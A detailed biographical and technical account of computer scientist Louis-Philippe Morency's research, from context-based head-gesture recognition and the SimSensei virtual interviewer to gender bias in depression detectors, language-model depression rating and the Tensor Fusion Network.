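# Louis-Philippe Morency: a career in multimodal machine learning, from head gestures to social bias in language models

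## Career in outline, and the doctoral work on head gestures at MIT

Louis-Philippe Morency is a Canadian computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He builds software that interprets words, tone of voice, faces and gestures together, a field called multimodal machine learning. He has also co-written two papers on social bias in language models, the programs that generate text by predicting the next word. His early research was on how a robot can detect a nod from the person in front of it.

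Morency's curriculum vitae from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Laval University in Quebec City (June 2000), followed by a master's (June 2002) and a doctorate in computer science (October 2006), both from MIT. Trevor Darrell supervised the doctorate. Morency stayed at MIT as a postdoctoral associate from 2006 and later joined the research faculty of the University of Southern California (USC). *Multimodal Human Behavior Analysis* (Song, Morency and Davis, 2012) gives his address as USC's Institute for Creative Technologies. While in California he was a lead co-investigator on SimSensei, a virtual interviewer that looks for signs of psychological distress. By October 2015 he was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. He told Cribbs (*Morency's Research Makes MultiSense for Doctors*,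 2015) that he chose the institute for its expertise in speech and language. He is now Leonardo Associate Professor of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon, according to the University of Colorado's profile *Louis-Philippe Morency*, and leads the Multimodal Communication and Machine Learning Laboratory (MultiComp Lab).

The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* put Morency on its "AI's 10 to Watch" list in 2008, and the World Economic Forum named him one of its Young Scientists in 2015. His biography on the page for the NAACL 2022 tutorial *Multimodal Machine Learning* also lists ten best-paper awards and a NetExplo Award, given in partnership with UNESCO.

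A modality is one channel of information, such as the words someone speaks, their tone of voice, their facial expression or a movement of the head. Fusion means combining information from several modalities into one prediction, for example that a person has just agreed. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or a moment of video, so that a model can do arithmetic on it. Models usually learn their embeddings from data, but Morency's MIT system used a simpler forerunner, a list of three numbers that the researchers designed by hand, each with an obvious meaning.

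### Anticipating a nod

In one study, Candace Sidner and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories found that more than half of the participants nodded at a humanoid robot's remarks, even though the robot could not interpret nods. Recognizing those nods would give a robot a simple and natural way to tell that a listener had followed, or had answered yes.

Head gestures are hard to recognize in video because heads move all the time, a conversational nod can be slight, and a glance down at the table looks much like the first half of a nod. Morency's doctoral thesis, *Context-based Visual Feedback Recognition* (2006), starts from the observation that people use context as well as sight to recognize these gestures. For example, someone who has just asked a yes/no question expects a nod or a shake, and interprets an ambiguous movement accordingly.

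A conversational robot already has the information it needs to do the same. Its dialogue manager, the program that tracks the conversation and decides what comes next, sends each sentence to a speech synthesiser before the robot utters it. The computer therefore has the words, the punctuation and an estimate of the sentence's length before the listener can react. Designers had used the dialogue manager to choose the robot's own words and gestures. Morency fed the same information into the robot's vision system, which he called visual feedback anticipation in his thesis. Lemon, Gruenstein and Peters had done something similar in speech recognition, letting a system's last utterance change the grammar it used to decode the reply, but Morency and his co-workers knew of no one who had tried it for gestures in conversation.

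The fullest account of the method is Morency, Sidner and colleagues (2005), in *Contextual Recognition of Head Gestures*, which won a best-paper award at that year's International Conference on Multimodal Interfaces. The system computes three numbers about eighteen times a second:

- a word feature, equal to 1 if the robot's current sentence contains the word pair "do you" and 0 if it doesn't;
- a punctuation feature, equal to 1 if the sentence ends in a question mark and 0 otherwise;
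- a timing feature, which starts at 1 when the robot begins the sentence and falls to 0 at its end.

If $t_0$ is the moment the sentence starts and $\delta_t$ its estimated duration, the timing feature at time $t$ is

$$f_t(t) = 1 - \left|\frac{t - t_0}{\delta_t}\right|$$

while the robot is speaking, and 0 in the pause that follows. Timing matters because listeners tend to give feedback during a speaker's pauses and just before them.

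If the robot takes two seconds to say "Do you see the copper in the glass?", a sentence from the paper, the three numbers are 1, 1 and 0.5 after one second. Once the robot has stopped, they are 1, 1 and 0, and the listener is very likely to answer with a nod or a shake of the head. If the robot had asked "What is in the glass?" instead, the numbers in the pause would be 0, 1 and 0, and the listener would probably speak or point, because a nod doesn't answer that question.

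The example also shows how crude the features are. None of them represents "what", so the software can distinguish the two questions only by the absence of "do you" from the second. "What do you see?" would therefore get the same code as a yes/no question, and a yes/no question without "do you" would not. The paper's sample dialogue includes one such question, when the robot asks "Would you like me to explain how this works?" Morency and his co-authors chose "do you" because it identified yes/no questions well in their training dialogues. They expected that other word pairs would help too, and left selecting them automatically to later work.

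From the three numbers, a first classifier scores how likely each gesture is at that moment, without any reference to the camera. It is a support vector machine, a standard method that keeps a subset of its training examples (the "support vectors") and judges a new case by its resemblance to them. For a new list of numbers $x$ the score, or margin, is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} y_i w_i K(x_i, x) + b, \qquad K(x_i, x) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2}$$

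Here $x_i$ is one of the $l$ stored examples, $y_i$ its label (gesture or no gesture), $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a constant. $K$ measures how similar the two lists are. It equals 1 when they match exactly and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. A positive margin means the gesture is likely. After training, the classifier scored nods highly near the end of any sentence or during a pause, but scored shakes highly only after questions. This makes sense, because people nod both to answer yes and to show that they are following a statement.

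The camera-based detector runs separately. A tracker estimates how fast the head is rotating, and a Fourier transform converts that signal into frequencies, since nodding and shaking are both rhythmic. Its own support vector machine then scores each gesture from these frequencies. On 30 recordings of people talking with a robot, this detector did better than a hidden Markov model, the technique that earlier nod detectors used.

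In the last step, another support vector machine takes the score from context and the score from the camera and decides whether a gesture has occurred. This is late fusion, because each source is scored separately before the scores are combined. Early fusion would put the raw contextual features and the camera's output into a single classifier. The researchers tried both on a small scale and found that they worked about equally well. They chose late fusion because many recorded conversations with robots include no head tracking, and a separate context classifier could learn from those as well. In the experiment itself, however, they trained both parts on the same recordings.

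### What the experiment found

The robot, Mel, held conversations of two to five minutes with visitors. Seven of them, in which Mel talked about its own abilities, served as training data and contained 236 robot utterances. The other nine, in which Mel demonstrated iGlassware, a table that could detect when a cup needed refilling, were used for testing. The researchers deliberately changed the topic because a context classifier that had only memorised one script would be useless on another. The test conversations were new only to a limited extent, however, since the robot and the dialogue software stayed the same.

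The researchers marked by hand each time a participant nodded or shook their head. They counted 274 nods and 14 shakes across all sixteen conversations, including 91 nods and 6 shakes in the nine test conversations.

| | Camera alone | Context alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nods detected | 75% | 42% | 90% |
| Shakes detected | 84% | 67% | 100% |
| Area under the curve, nods | 0.9543 | 0.7923 | 0.9722 |
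| Area under the curve, shakes | 0.9782 | 0.8521 | 0.9684 |

For the percentages in the upper half, Morency and colleagues compared the three versions at a setting where each falsely detected a nod in 5% of the video frames that contained no gesture, because any detector can catch more nods if it is made more sensitive. At eighteen frames a second, that is roughly 50 seconds of false detections in 17 minutes of gesture-free video, which is a lot for a robot that might take a nod as a yes. The area under the curve summarises performance over every possible setting, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

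The result holds up reasonably well for nods. Context alone is a poor detector, as expected, because it ignores the person entirely. But adding it to the camera-based detector recovered about 14 of the nods that the camera had missed and increased the area under the curve. The difference between the camera-based and combined systems was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.039, nine participants). For example, the camera-based detector once falsely reported a nod in the middle of one of Mel's sentences. Listeners seldom nod at that point, so the context score was low, which weakened the false alarm in the combined score.

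The experiment can't show whether context helps with detecting head shakes. The test included only six, so the rise from 84% to 100% means that the combined system caught six instead of five. A detector with a true success rate of 84% would by luck catch all six about a third of the time. The area under the curve fell slightly, from 0.9782 to 0.9684, so over the whole range of settings the combined system was, if anything, a little worse at detecting shakes than the camera alone. The paper says that showing a significant difference for shakes would take more samples. *Contextual Recognition of Head Gestures* (Morency and Darrell, 2006), the short version written for MIT's research abstracts, repeats the rise from 84% to 100% and gives the total of 14 shakes, but omits that only six were in the test. Someone who read only that version would overestimate the shake detector.

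Morency also applied the idea beyond robots. In *Head Gesture Recognition in Intelligent Interfaces* (2006), he and Darrell built prototypes that let a computer user confirm a dialog box or move through a document with a head gesture. The context in these prototypes comes from events on the screen, since a nod is much more likely just after a dialog box appears with a question.

### A model of whole sequences

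Support vector machines score each moment by itself, but a nod is a short sequence of movements down, up and perhaps down again. The thesis introduced a new model to deal with this limitation, the frame-based hidden-state conditional random field. In 2007 Morency published it with Ariadna Quattoni and Darrell as the latent-dynamic conditional random field, the name used in later papers.

An ordinary conditional random field labels every frame of a video jointly. It can learn that a "nod" frame usually follows another "nod" frame and that nods eventually end, but it treats all nod frames as alike. The hidden conditional random field, a related model on which Morency had also worked, represents the internal parts of a gesture but assigns one label to a whole clip. It therefore needs video that has already been cut into clips, whereas a robot in conversation receives a continuous stream.

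The new model does both jobs. Each label gets its own private set of hidden states, which nobody labels in the training data. The states belonging to "nod" might come to stand for the downstroke and the upstroke, for instance; training settles what they represent. Write $x$ for the sequence of observations, $y$ for the sequence of labels, $h$ for a sequence of hidden states and $\theta$ for the learned parameters. The probability of a labelling is then

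$$P(y \mid x, \theta) = \sum_{h:\, h_j \in H_{y_j}} P(h \mid x, \theta)$$

The model computes the probability of a labelling by adding up the probabilities of all paths through the hidden states that fit the labels. A path fits if its state at each frame $j$ belongs to $H_{y_j}$, the set of states for that frame's label. No two labels share a state, so each path fits exactly one labelling, which keeps the sum manageable. In *Latent-Dynamic Discriminative Models for Continuous Gesture Recognition*, Morency tested the model on three datasets of head and eye gestures, where it compared well with support vector machines, hidden Markov models and ordinary conditional random fields.

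Morency and Darrell's *Conditional Sequence Model for Context-based Recognition of Gaze Aversion* (2007) then combined the two halves of the thesis, using the sequence model to learn from dialogue context when a person was looking away. People avert their eyes while they think, often to keep their turn in the conversation, and an agent that mistakes the silence for the end of an answer will interrupt. Six people talked with an animated character for ten to twelve minutes each, and the researchers tested the system on each person after training it on the others. Adding dialogue context improved recognition (p = 0.043), and the new model did better than the same three alternatives, though the evidence again comes from very few people.

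### Watson

Morency packaged much of this work as software that other researchers could use. The Watson library tracks a person's head in real time and reports nods, shakes and the direction of gaze. It grew out of Morency's earlier work on estimating the position of three-dimensional objects, as an undergraduate at Laval, and on tracking heads with a stereo camera, for a master's thesis at MIT.

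The technical difficulty in such tracking is drift. A tracker that measures how far the head has moved since the previous frame makes a tiny error each time, and over several minutes these errors add up until the estimate no longer matches the head's actual position. Watson stores snapshots of the head in different poses, according to Morency's *WATSON User Guide* (2007). When the head returns to a pose close to a stored one, the program also compares the new image with that snapshot, which keeps the total error bounded. Watson ran at 25 frames a second on a Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor of the time, according to MIT CSAIL's *WATSON* page. Early versions needed a stereo camera, but from version 2.0 a plain USB webcam was enough.

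Morency reports in the thesis abstract that more than 70 researchers had downloaded Watson, and names Mitsubishi's laboratory, USC, the Japanese telephone company NTT and the MIT Media Lab among the groups that had used it successfully. The count is Morency's own, and downloads don't show how many researchers got the software working. Watson later appeared on SourceForge, a code-sharing site, under a licence that allows commercial use, unlike MIT's original terms. USC ICT's *Watson* page documents it as a component of the Virtual Human Toolkit, the Institute for Creative Technologies' software for building animated characters that converse with people.

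## Virtual interviewers and the detection of psychological distress

The Institute for Creative Technologies used the toolkit's architecture for SimSensei, in which an on-screen character named Ellie interviews a person for 15 to 25 minutes about their life and mood. A camera and a microphone record the answers, and software measures how the person speaks, looks and moves. The aim was to give clinicians measurements that correlate with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), to supplement the questionnaires they already use. The US defence research agency DARPA and the US Army paid for the work.

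*SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) names Morency and Albert Rizzo as the project's principal investigators. The paper has 22 authors, so credit is hard to divide exactly, but Morency seems to have worked mainly on perception. He had co-developed two of the system's trackers, one for the head and one for the face. He was also first author of *SimSensei Demonstration* (Morency, Stratou and colleagues, 2015), which concentrates on what the system measures. Jonathan Gratch, who had earlier built a "rapport agent", a character that nods and smiles while someone talks, led the paper on the project's recordings. Stacy Marsella and Margaux Lhommet worked on the software that generates Ellie's gestures, and the social psychologist Gale Lucas led the study of whether people confide in Ellie.

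### How the interview works

The team first recorded 120 face-to-face interviews to learn what good interviewers do. It then recorded 140 Wizard-of-Oz interviews, in which two hidden operators controlled Ellie, one choosing the words and the other the nods and smiles. The operators' choices became the model for the automatic version, which interviewed 91 people.

The automated version of Ellie has about 100 fixed utterances, including 60 main questions in a mostly fixed order. The first questions are small talk, such as where the person comes from. The next are about symptoms, such as how easy it is to get a good night's sleep. The last ones, such as "What are you most proud of?", are meant to lift the person's mood before they leave.

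After each answer, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and four classifiers process it. One identifies the type of utterance, such as a statement or a "yes". Another detects expected replies to small talk, such as the names of cities, and another detects answers to particular questions, for instance that someone is close to their family. The remaining classifier judges whether the answer is positive, negative or neutral. It looks up each word $w$ in a sentiment dictionary, where the word may have several entries $E(w)$ for its different senses, and averages their scores:

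$$v(w) = \frac{\sum_{e \in E(w)} \left(\text{Pos}(e) - \text{Neg}(e)\right)}{|E(w)|}$$

The average over all the words then determines the label. Answers with fewer than three words or an explicit negation count as neutral, because averaging is most often wrong for such answers.

Ellie's responses follow simple rules. In one example from the paper, Ellie asks how a participant has been feeling and gets the reply "Not good at all". The reply lasts less than four seconds, so Ellie asks to hear more. The participant then talks at length about leaving prison and regretting past decisions. The classifier scores this as negative, and Ellie says "I'm sorry", although nothing in the program represents prison or regret. The designers accepted such shallow understanding because people's stories vary too much for the software to interpret. They left out exclamations like "wow!", which the hidden operators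 had used, because timing them well would often have required a much deeper understanding of what the person had said.

### What MultiSense measures

MultiSense, the perception software, synchronises the video and audio and runs several trackers on them at once. It uses the trackers' output to compute the position and angle of the head, the direction of gaze, the intensity of a smile, the strength or absence of expressions such as anger, disgust and joy, and the share of time the person spends speaking.

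SimSensei uses the measurements in two ways. During the interview, they help Ellie nod or return a smile at a suitable moment. Morency's earlier work at MIT had used the dialogue to help the camera anticipate a nod, and SimSensei also uses what it detects to guide the dialogue. At the end, a summary of the same measurements provides possible signs of distress. In the operator-controlled interviews, participants who scored as depressed on a questionnaire varied their head movements less and were less expressive on average, and their voice quality also differed.

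These differences between groups don't show that MultiSense can tell whether a particular person is depressed. The 2014 evaluation collected participants' impressions and didn't test that ability. Of those who met the automatic Ellie, 88% agreed that they were willing to share information, but only 28% agreed that Ellie was sensitive to their body language. They reported about as much rapport as people in the face-to-face interviews (75.4 against 74.4), while the operator-controlled version scored higher than both (80.7). The three groups came from successive stages of the project rather than random assignment, so they may have differed in other ways.

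More researchers have probably worked with the project's recordings than with Ellie. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014), with Morency as last author, presented the collection. Its best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, contains interviews with 189 people in which hidden operators controlled Ellie. Researchers receive the audio, the transcripts and the participants' scores on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions scored from 0 to 3 and a cutoff of 10 for depression. To protect privacy, they receive facial measurements that software extracted from the video, but not the video itself. The *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement*, which covers a larger version, also forbids users to publish anything that identifies a participant. A model trained on the PHQ-8 labels predicts a questionnaire result, which is not the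 same as a clinician's diagnosis.

### Do people tell a computer more?

Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency tested whether people open up more when they believe no human is listening, and published the result in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2014 as *It's Only a Computer: Virtual Humans Increase Willingness to Disclose*. A conference paper from the same year by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, *It's Only a Computer*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

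The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They told a randomly chosen half that Ellie was a computer program, and the rest that Ellie was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Regardless of what they were told, some participants talked to the automatic Ellie and others to the operator-controlled one, so participants could be mistaken about which they were talking to.

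| Total score after the interview | Told "computer" | Told "human" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.54 | 18.61 | 0.03 |
| Managing one's image | 56.29 | 59.76 | 0.05 |
| Usability of the system | 72.46 | 68.54 | 0.075 |

People who thought they were alone with a program were less afraid of being judged and less concerned to look good. Who actually controlled Ellie made no difference to either score. Both effects are modest, a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation. (The paper prints 0.75 for fear, which doesn't fit its own test statistic.)

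The exclusions are a weakness. The researchers recruited 239 people but kept only 154. They removed 21 sessions because an operator had learned what the participant had been told, and 64 people because they afterwards gave the wrong answer about who controlled Ellie. If sceptical people are also more guarded, and one story was harder to believe than the other, the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

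In the conference paper, Gratch and colleagues measured only how participants felt, not whether they disclosed more, and they say that objective measures are still needed. For the journal article, according to the trade publication MD+DI, the team analysed video of the interviews and found that participants who believed they were talking to a program were more open, even about embarrassing matters. These participants did disclose more, but their openness on video doesn't prove that their answers were true. The experiment also compared two beliefs about Ellie, not Ellie with a doctor, so it can't support a claim as strong as the one in USC Today, which presented the study as a compelling reason for doctors to use virtual humans for screening.

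The effect may also be hard to maintain in practice. It depends on people believing that nobody is watching, but SimSensei was designed to pass its measurements to a clinician. Patients who know this might hold back again. Gratch and colleagues collected no data on trust or privacy. They cite other research in which patients became more concerned with looking good over repeated conversations with a virtual human.

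### Morency's view of what the tools are for

In 2015, after moving to Carnegie Mellon, Morency gave two interviews about this work. He told Cribbs that he wanted to understand speech and gesture together, and the article presents MultiSense as a more objective aid to diagnosis, since no blood test exists for depression. He told Oliver Cann of the World Economic Forum that clinicians had always judged nonverbal behaviour subjectively and that algorithms could now judge it objectively. He said that using the technology in mental health was a long-term goal and that he expected remote medicine to benefit. "But I don't think computers will ever replace doctors," he added.

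Morency didn't address privacy in either published interview, though he told Cann that his group was already working with internet companies to measure how people responded to online adverts and videos. A patient who agrees to a clinical interview knows roughly what the camera is for, but someone watching an advert may not.

### Can a face reveal a feeling?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes that facial movements alone reveal what someone feels. A person may smile from amusement, politeness or nerves, and an amused person may not smile at all, so an observer needs context. Her argument, which appeared again in November 2026 in Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, concerns emotion recognition in general. The article opens with examples of systems that Morency did not build, such as software that rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy in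 2005 and office doors in Beijing that opened for a smile.

The objection applies most directly to MultiSense's scores for "anger" or "joy", if a clinician takes them as reports of feelings. It is weaker against the finding about head movement, because a correlation between stillness and a depression score can be measured without assuming what the person felt at any moment. SimSensei's fixed questions also keep part of the context constant. But the same behaviour can still have different causes, and a clinician can't tell from a correlation across a group which one applies to a given patient.

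Morency doesn't appear to have replied to Barrett directly. His group's closest answer is *Toward Multimodal Modeling of Emotional Expressiveness* (2020), which cites Barrett and concedes that science has no agreed way to define emotional displays, so they cannot yet be measured objectively. The researchers instead predict how expressive a person seems to human observers. In a related paper, Lin, Girard and Morency define expressiveness as how much someone shows feeling of any kind. This easier task avoids much of Barrett's objection, and the position is more cautious than Morency's 2015 claim of objectivity. The 2020 paper also gives a practical reason for caution. A drug's side effects can change a patient's behaviour, and a clinician should then be able to discount the prediction.

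### Gender bias in models trained on the interviews

Bailey and Plumbley (2020) raised a different criticism, about the corpus itself, in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*. In the interviews that researchers use for training, they counted 17 depressed speakers among the 44 women (39%) and 14 among the 63 men (22%). A model can therefore improve its score by detecting from the voice that the speaker is a woman, without learning anything about depression.

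To see whether this happens, they rebuilt DepAudioNet, an existing depression detector, and retrained it on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed men and women. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.627 to 0.539. Before balancing, the model scored 0.619 on depressed women and only 0.279 on depressed men. The scores of versions that learned from the raw sound changed much less, between a 5% loss and a 3% gain, perhaps because DepAudioNet's input emphasises pitch. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test used 35 people, only five of them depressed men.

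Hu, Liu and colleagues found the same imbalance in a larger part of the corpus (38.1% of women, 24.1% of men) in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025). To correct for it, they estimate what the model would predict from gender alone and subtract that from its full prediction. They report that this reduced the bias and improved detection in two models.

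Women have higher rates of depression than men, about twice as high according to Hu and colleagues, so the imbalance isn't necessarily a data collection error. It becomes harmful when a detector relies on gender, because the detector will then flag healthy women too often and miss depressed men, whatever the true rates are.

Both papers name the corpus and Ellie, but they test detectors that other researchers designed, not MultiSense. Morency seems to have published no reply. But he had co-written a 2014 paper with Giota Stratou, Stefan Scherer and Gratch on how gender affects automatic indicators of depression and PTSD, so the team knew gender mattered six years before Bailey and Plumbley's study.

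### From faces to transcripts

More recently, *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025), with Morency as last author, tested whether language models can rate depression from only the words of an interview, without the face or voice. The study used 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each, a trained research assistant had rated the patient on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which scores ten symptoms from 0 to 6. These ratings are closer to clinical practice than the PHQ-8 scores in the older corpus, though each interview had only one rater.

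Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model labels the speakers and finds the passage about each symptom. A second model then receives that passage, a definition of the symptom, a description of what the scores mean and some worked examples, and returns a rating. Kebe and colleagues compared 25 open-source models. They also compared two ways of getting a total: asking for it directly from the whole transcript, or asking for the ten ratings $\hat{y}_i$ separately and adding them up:

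$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \hat{y}_i$$

Adding up worked better. With Qwen 2.5 (72B), the average error in the total fell from 5.5 points to 3.8. Another model's error fell from 21.1 to 4.0, partly because the scoring rule counted an unusable answer as an error of 60 points. Models that write out their reasoning first had no general advantage and clearly helped only when the researchers removed the definitions and examples from the prompt.

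Kebe and colleagues treat an average error below 6 points as clinically acceptable. That threshold comes from research on changes in patients' scores, and an acceptable average can still hide large errors for individuals. Errors were also larger for sicker patients. Low errors on single symptoms can also be misleading. For appetite, the best models were off by about 0.4 points on average, but 68% of patients scored 0, so always answering 0 would have been off by only 0.9 on average. The statistical analysis of the errors includes severity and transcript length but not gender, so it can't show whether these models share the bias of the older detectors.

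Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, an outside group working for the clinical-trials company Clario, have since applied the prompt to 251 interviews from drug trials. In *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026), they report average errors of 4.0 to 4.1 points with three language models, which suggests that the method works beyond one hospital population. But a much smaller model that they had trained on 1,100 of their own interviews did better, with an error of 3.0 points.

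Kebe and colleagues found that "apparent sadness", which clinicians judge partly from the patient's face and posture, was one of the hardest symptoms to assess. They take this as a sign that text is not enough and recommend adding video and sound, though they didn't test a model that used them. Fodor and colleagues' results only partly support this view. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was weaker for apparent sadness (a correlation of 0.64) than for appetite (0.83), but it was almost as weak for reported sadness (0.65). Patients describe reported sadness in words, so the lack of video can't fully explain the weaker agreement.

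## The MultiComp Lab at Carnegie Mellon: methods, datasets and students

Morency's MultiComp Lab has studied what faces and voices add to words in many settings besides psychiatry. It develops software that can analyse, recognise and predict people's subtle communicative behaviour in social interactions, according to the University of Colorado profile. Its central technical problem is multimodal machine learning, where the data take very different forms but depend on one another.

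In *Multimodal Machine Learning: A Survey and Taxonomy*, Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017) divided that problem into five challenges:

- **Representation** means turning the modalities into numbers that a model can use together. Words are discrete symbols, while sound and video are continuous signals.
- **Translation** means producing one modality from another, such as a caption from a photograph. Many captions may be correct, so it is hard to score the result.
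- **Alignment** means finding which parts correspond, such as the steps of a written recipe and the moments of a cooking video.
- **Fusion** is what a speech recogniser does when it uses lip movements as well as sound to identify a word.
- **Co-learning** means using what a model has learned from one modality to help with another, especially one with little data.

Adding modalities doesn't always improve predictions. People who hear "ba-ba" while watching someone say "ga-ga" perceive "da-da". This illusion, the McGurk effect, encouraged engineers to add lip-reading to speech recognition. But Baltrušaitis and colleagues explain that the video helped mainly when the sound was noisy, because the two carried much the same information. They also cite a meta-analysis of emotion recognition in which adding modalities usually helped, but less so when the emotions occurred naturally.

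In *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), Liang, Zadeh and Morency revised the list to six challenges. They made fusion part of representation, translation part of a wider challenge called generation, and co-learning part of one called transference. They kept alignment and added reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from multimodal evidence in several steps, and quantification, which includes measuring how the modalities in a dataset relate and what a trained model has learned from them.

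The revised survey also distinguishes connections from interactions. A connection exists in the data, for example between a photograph of a dog and the word "dog". An interaction arises only when a model uses both modalities for a task. If a smile and a kind remark both indicate approval, the interaction is redundant, and the second modality may only raise the model's confidence. If a sarcastic tone reverses the meaning of a compliment, the model needs both the tone and the words to interpret it.

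### The Tensor Fusion Network

Amir Zadeh, one of Morency's doctoral students, worked on models that could learn how words, facial expressions and voice interact. In *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Zadeh, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the example of a film reviewer who says "This movie is sick", which is praise if the reviewer smiles and a complaint if the reviewer frowns. A loud voice alone leaves the meaning ambiguous, but combined with a smile it makes the praise stronger.

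Late fusion, which Morency had used in his thesis for camera and context, loses most of the detail before it combines the modalities. Early fusion keeps the detail by joining the modalities' lists of numbers end to end, but the rest of the network must then learn which combinations matter. The Tensor Fusion Network computes every combination explicitly.

It first makes an embedding for each modality. A recurrent network, which reads words in order and keeps a running memory, turns the spoken words into 128 numbers. Other software takes measurements of the face in every video frame, including muscle movements, head position and signs of emotions such as joy. The model averages these measurements over the whole remark and compresses them into 32 numbers. It does the same with pitch and other properties of the voice. Averaging discards timing, so a smile at the start looks the same as a smile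 at the end.

The fusion step adds an extra 1 to each embedding and then takes the outer product, which multiplies every number in each list by every number in the others. If $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^l$, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^v$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^a$ are the embeddings for language, vision and sound, each with its extra 1, and $\otimes$ stands for the outer product, the result is

$$\mathbf{z}^m = \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^l \otimes \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^v \otimes \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^a$$

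If each embedding had only two numbers, $(l_1, l_2)$, $(v_1, v_2)$ and $(a_1, a_2)$, the extra 1 would bring each to three, and their outer product would be a cube with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries.

| Kind of entry | Example | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| One modality | $l_1 \times 1 \times 1$ | 6 |
| Two modalities | $l_1 \times v_1 \times 1$ | 12 |
| Three modalities | $l_1 \times v_1 \times a_1$ | 8 |
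| Constant | $1 \times 1 \times 1$ | 1 |

Without the extra 1s, the cube would contain only the eight three-way products, so the network would have no values that depend on the words alone.

To see why products help, let $l_1$ be 1 if the speaker says "sick" and 0 otherwise, and let $v_1$ be 1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. Then $l_1 \times v_1$ is 1 for "sick" with a smile, −1 for "sick" with a frown, and 0 if the word is absent. By giving this one entry a large weight, the network can let the face decide what "sick" means without changing how it treats other sentences. (Real embeddings are learned, so their numbers rarely have such tidy meanings.)

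The disadvantage is that the real cube has 129 × 33 × 33 = 140,481 entries, while joining the same embeddings end to end gives 192. Each of the 128 units in the next layer needs a weight for every entry, so that layer has about 18 million weights, but the dataset had only 2,199 labelled remarks. Zadeh and colleagues point out that the outer product itself has no weights to learn, and they saw little overfitting in practice. A fourth modality with 32 numbers would multiply the cube's size by 33, to more than 4.6 million entries.

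Later methods, including low-rank fusion from Morency's own group, avoid building the cube. One unit's weights form a cube $W$ of the same size, and low-rank fusion restricts $W$ to a sum of $r$ outer products of short lists. The unit's weighted sum over the whole cube then becomes

$$\langle W, \mathbf{z}^m \rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{r} (\mathbf{w}^l_k \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^l)(\mathbf{w}^v_k \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^v)(\mathbf{w}^a_k \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{z}}^a)$$

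The model computes a weighted sum for each modality, multiplies the three results, and repeats this $r$ times. Each unit needs 195 weights per repetition instead of 140,481, and another modality adds to that number rather than multiplying it. But a model with a small $r$ can't represent every pattern of combinations.

Zadeh and colleagues tested the original network on CMU-MOSI, a set of spoken film reviews. The table gives the share of remarks that each version correctly classified as positive or negative.

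| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Voice only | 65.1% |
| Face only | 66.8% |
| Best earlier multimodal system | 73.1% |
| Words only | 74.8% |
| All three, joined end to end | 75.2% |
| Tensor fusion without three-way products | 75.3% |
| Full Tensor Fusion Network | 77.1% |
| People | 85.7% |

The full network beat the earlier system by 4 points, a record at the time. But the words-only version beat that system by 1.7 points, so face and voice account for only the other 2.3. The three-way products added 1.8 points, or about 40 remarks out of 2,199, and the paper doesn't test whether so small a difference could be due to chance. The researchers did check whether the gain came only from the network's size, and found that larger versions of the end-to-end network performed no better than the small one.

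The benefit is clearer in one of the paper's hand-picked examples, in which a reviewer says "I gave it a B" with a smile and an excited voice. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the remark 1.4. The words-only version predicted 0.44 because it could not interpret "a B", while the full network predicted 1.22.

### From film reviews to social situations

CMU-MOSI's 2,199 remarks come from YouTube videos in which 93 people review films. The remarks average about 12 words and a little over four seconds, so the whole dataset is only about two and a half hours long. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated each remark on a seven-step scale from very negative to very positive. Their agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

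In 2018 Zadeh, Liang, Morency and others released a much larger successor, CMU-MOSEI, with about 70 hours of video and 1,000 speakers. It keeps the sentiment scale and adds labels for six emotions, including happiness and anger. Zadeh led CMU-MOSEAS (2020), which extended the approach to Spanish, Portuguese, German and French. These collections mostly show one person talking to a camera, so a model can learn how people express an opinion from them, but not how a listener responds.

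Social-IQ, which Zadeh and colleagues published in 2019, moved to scenes with several people. It has 1,250 short videos and 7,500 questions about what the people in them are doing, feeling or intending. People wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. Alex Wilf and colleagues revised the dataset in 2023 as Social-IQ 2.0. Its validation set has 145 one-minute videos and 943 four-choice questions, such as "Why is the audience laughing?"

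Morency's current student Leena Mathur has used this version to test recent models. In *Social Caption*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) gave each model one video frame per second, with and without a transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 82.1% of questions correctly, compared with about 85% for people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have closed this gap.

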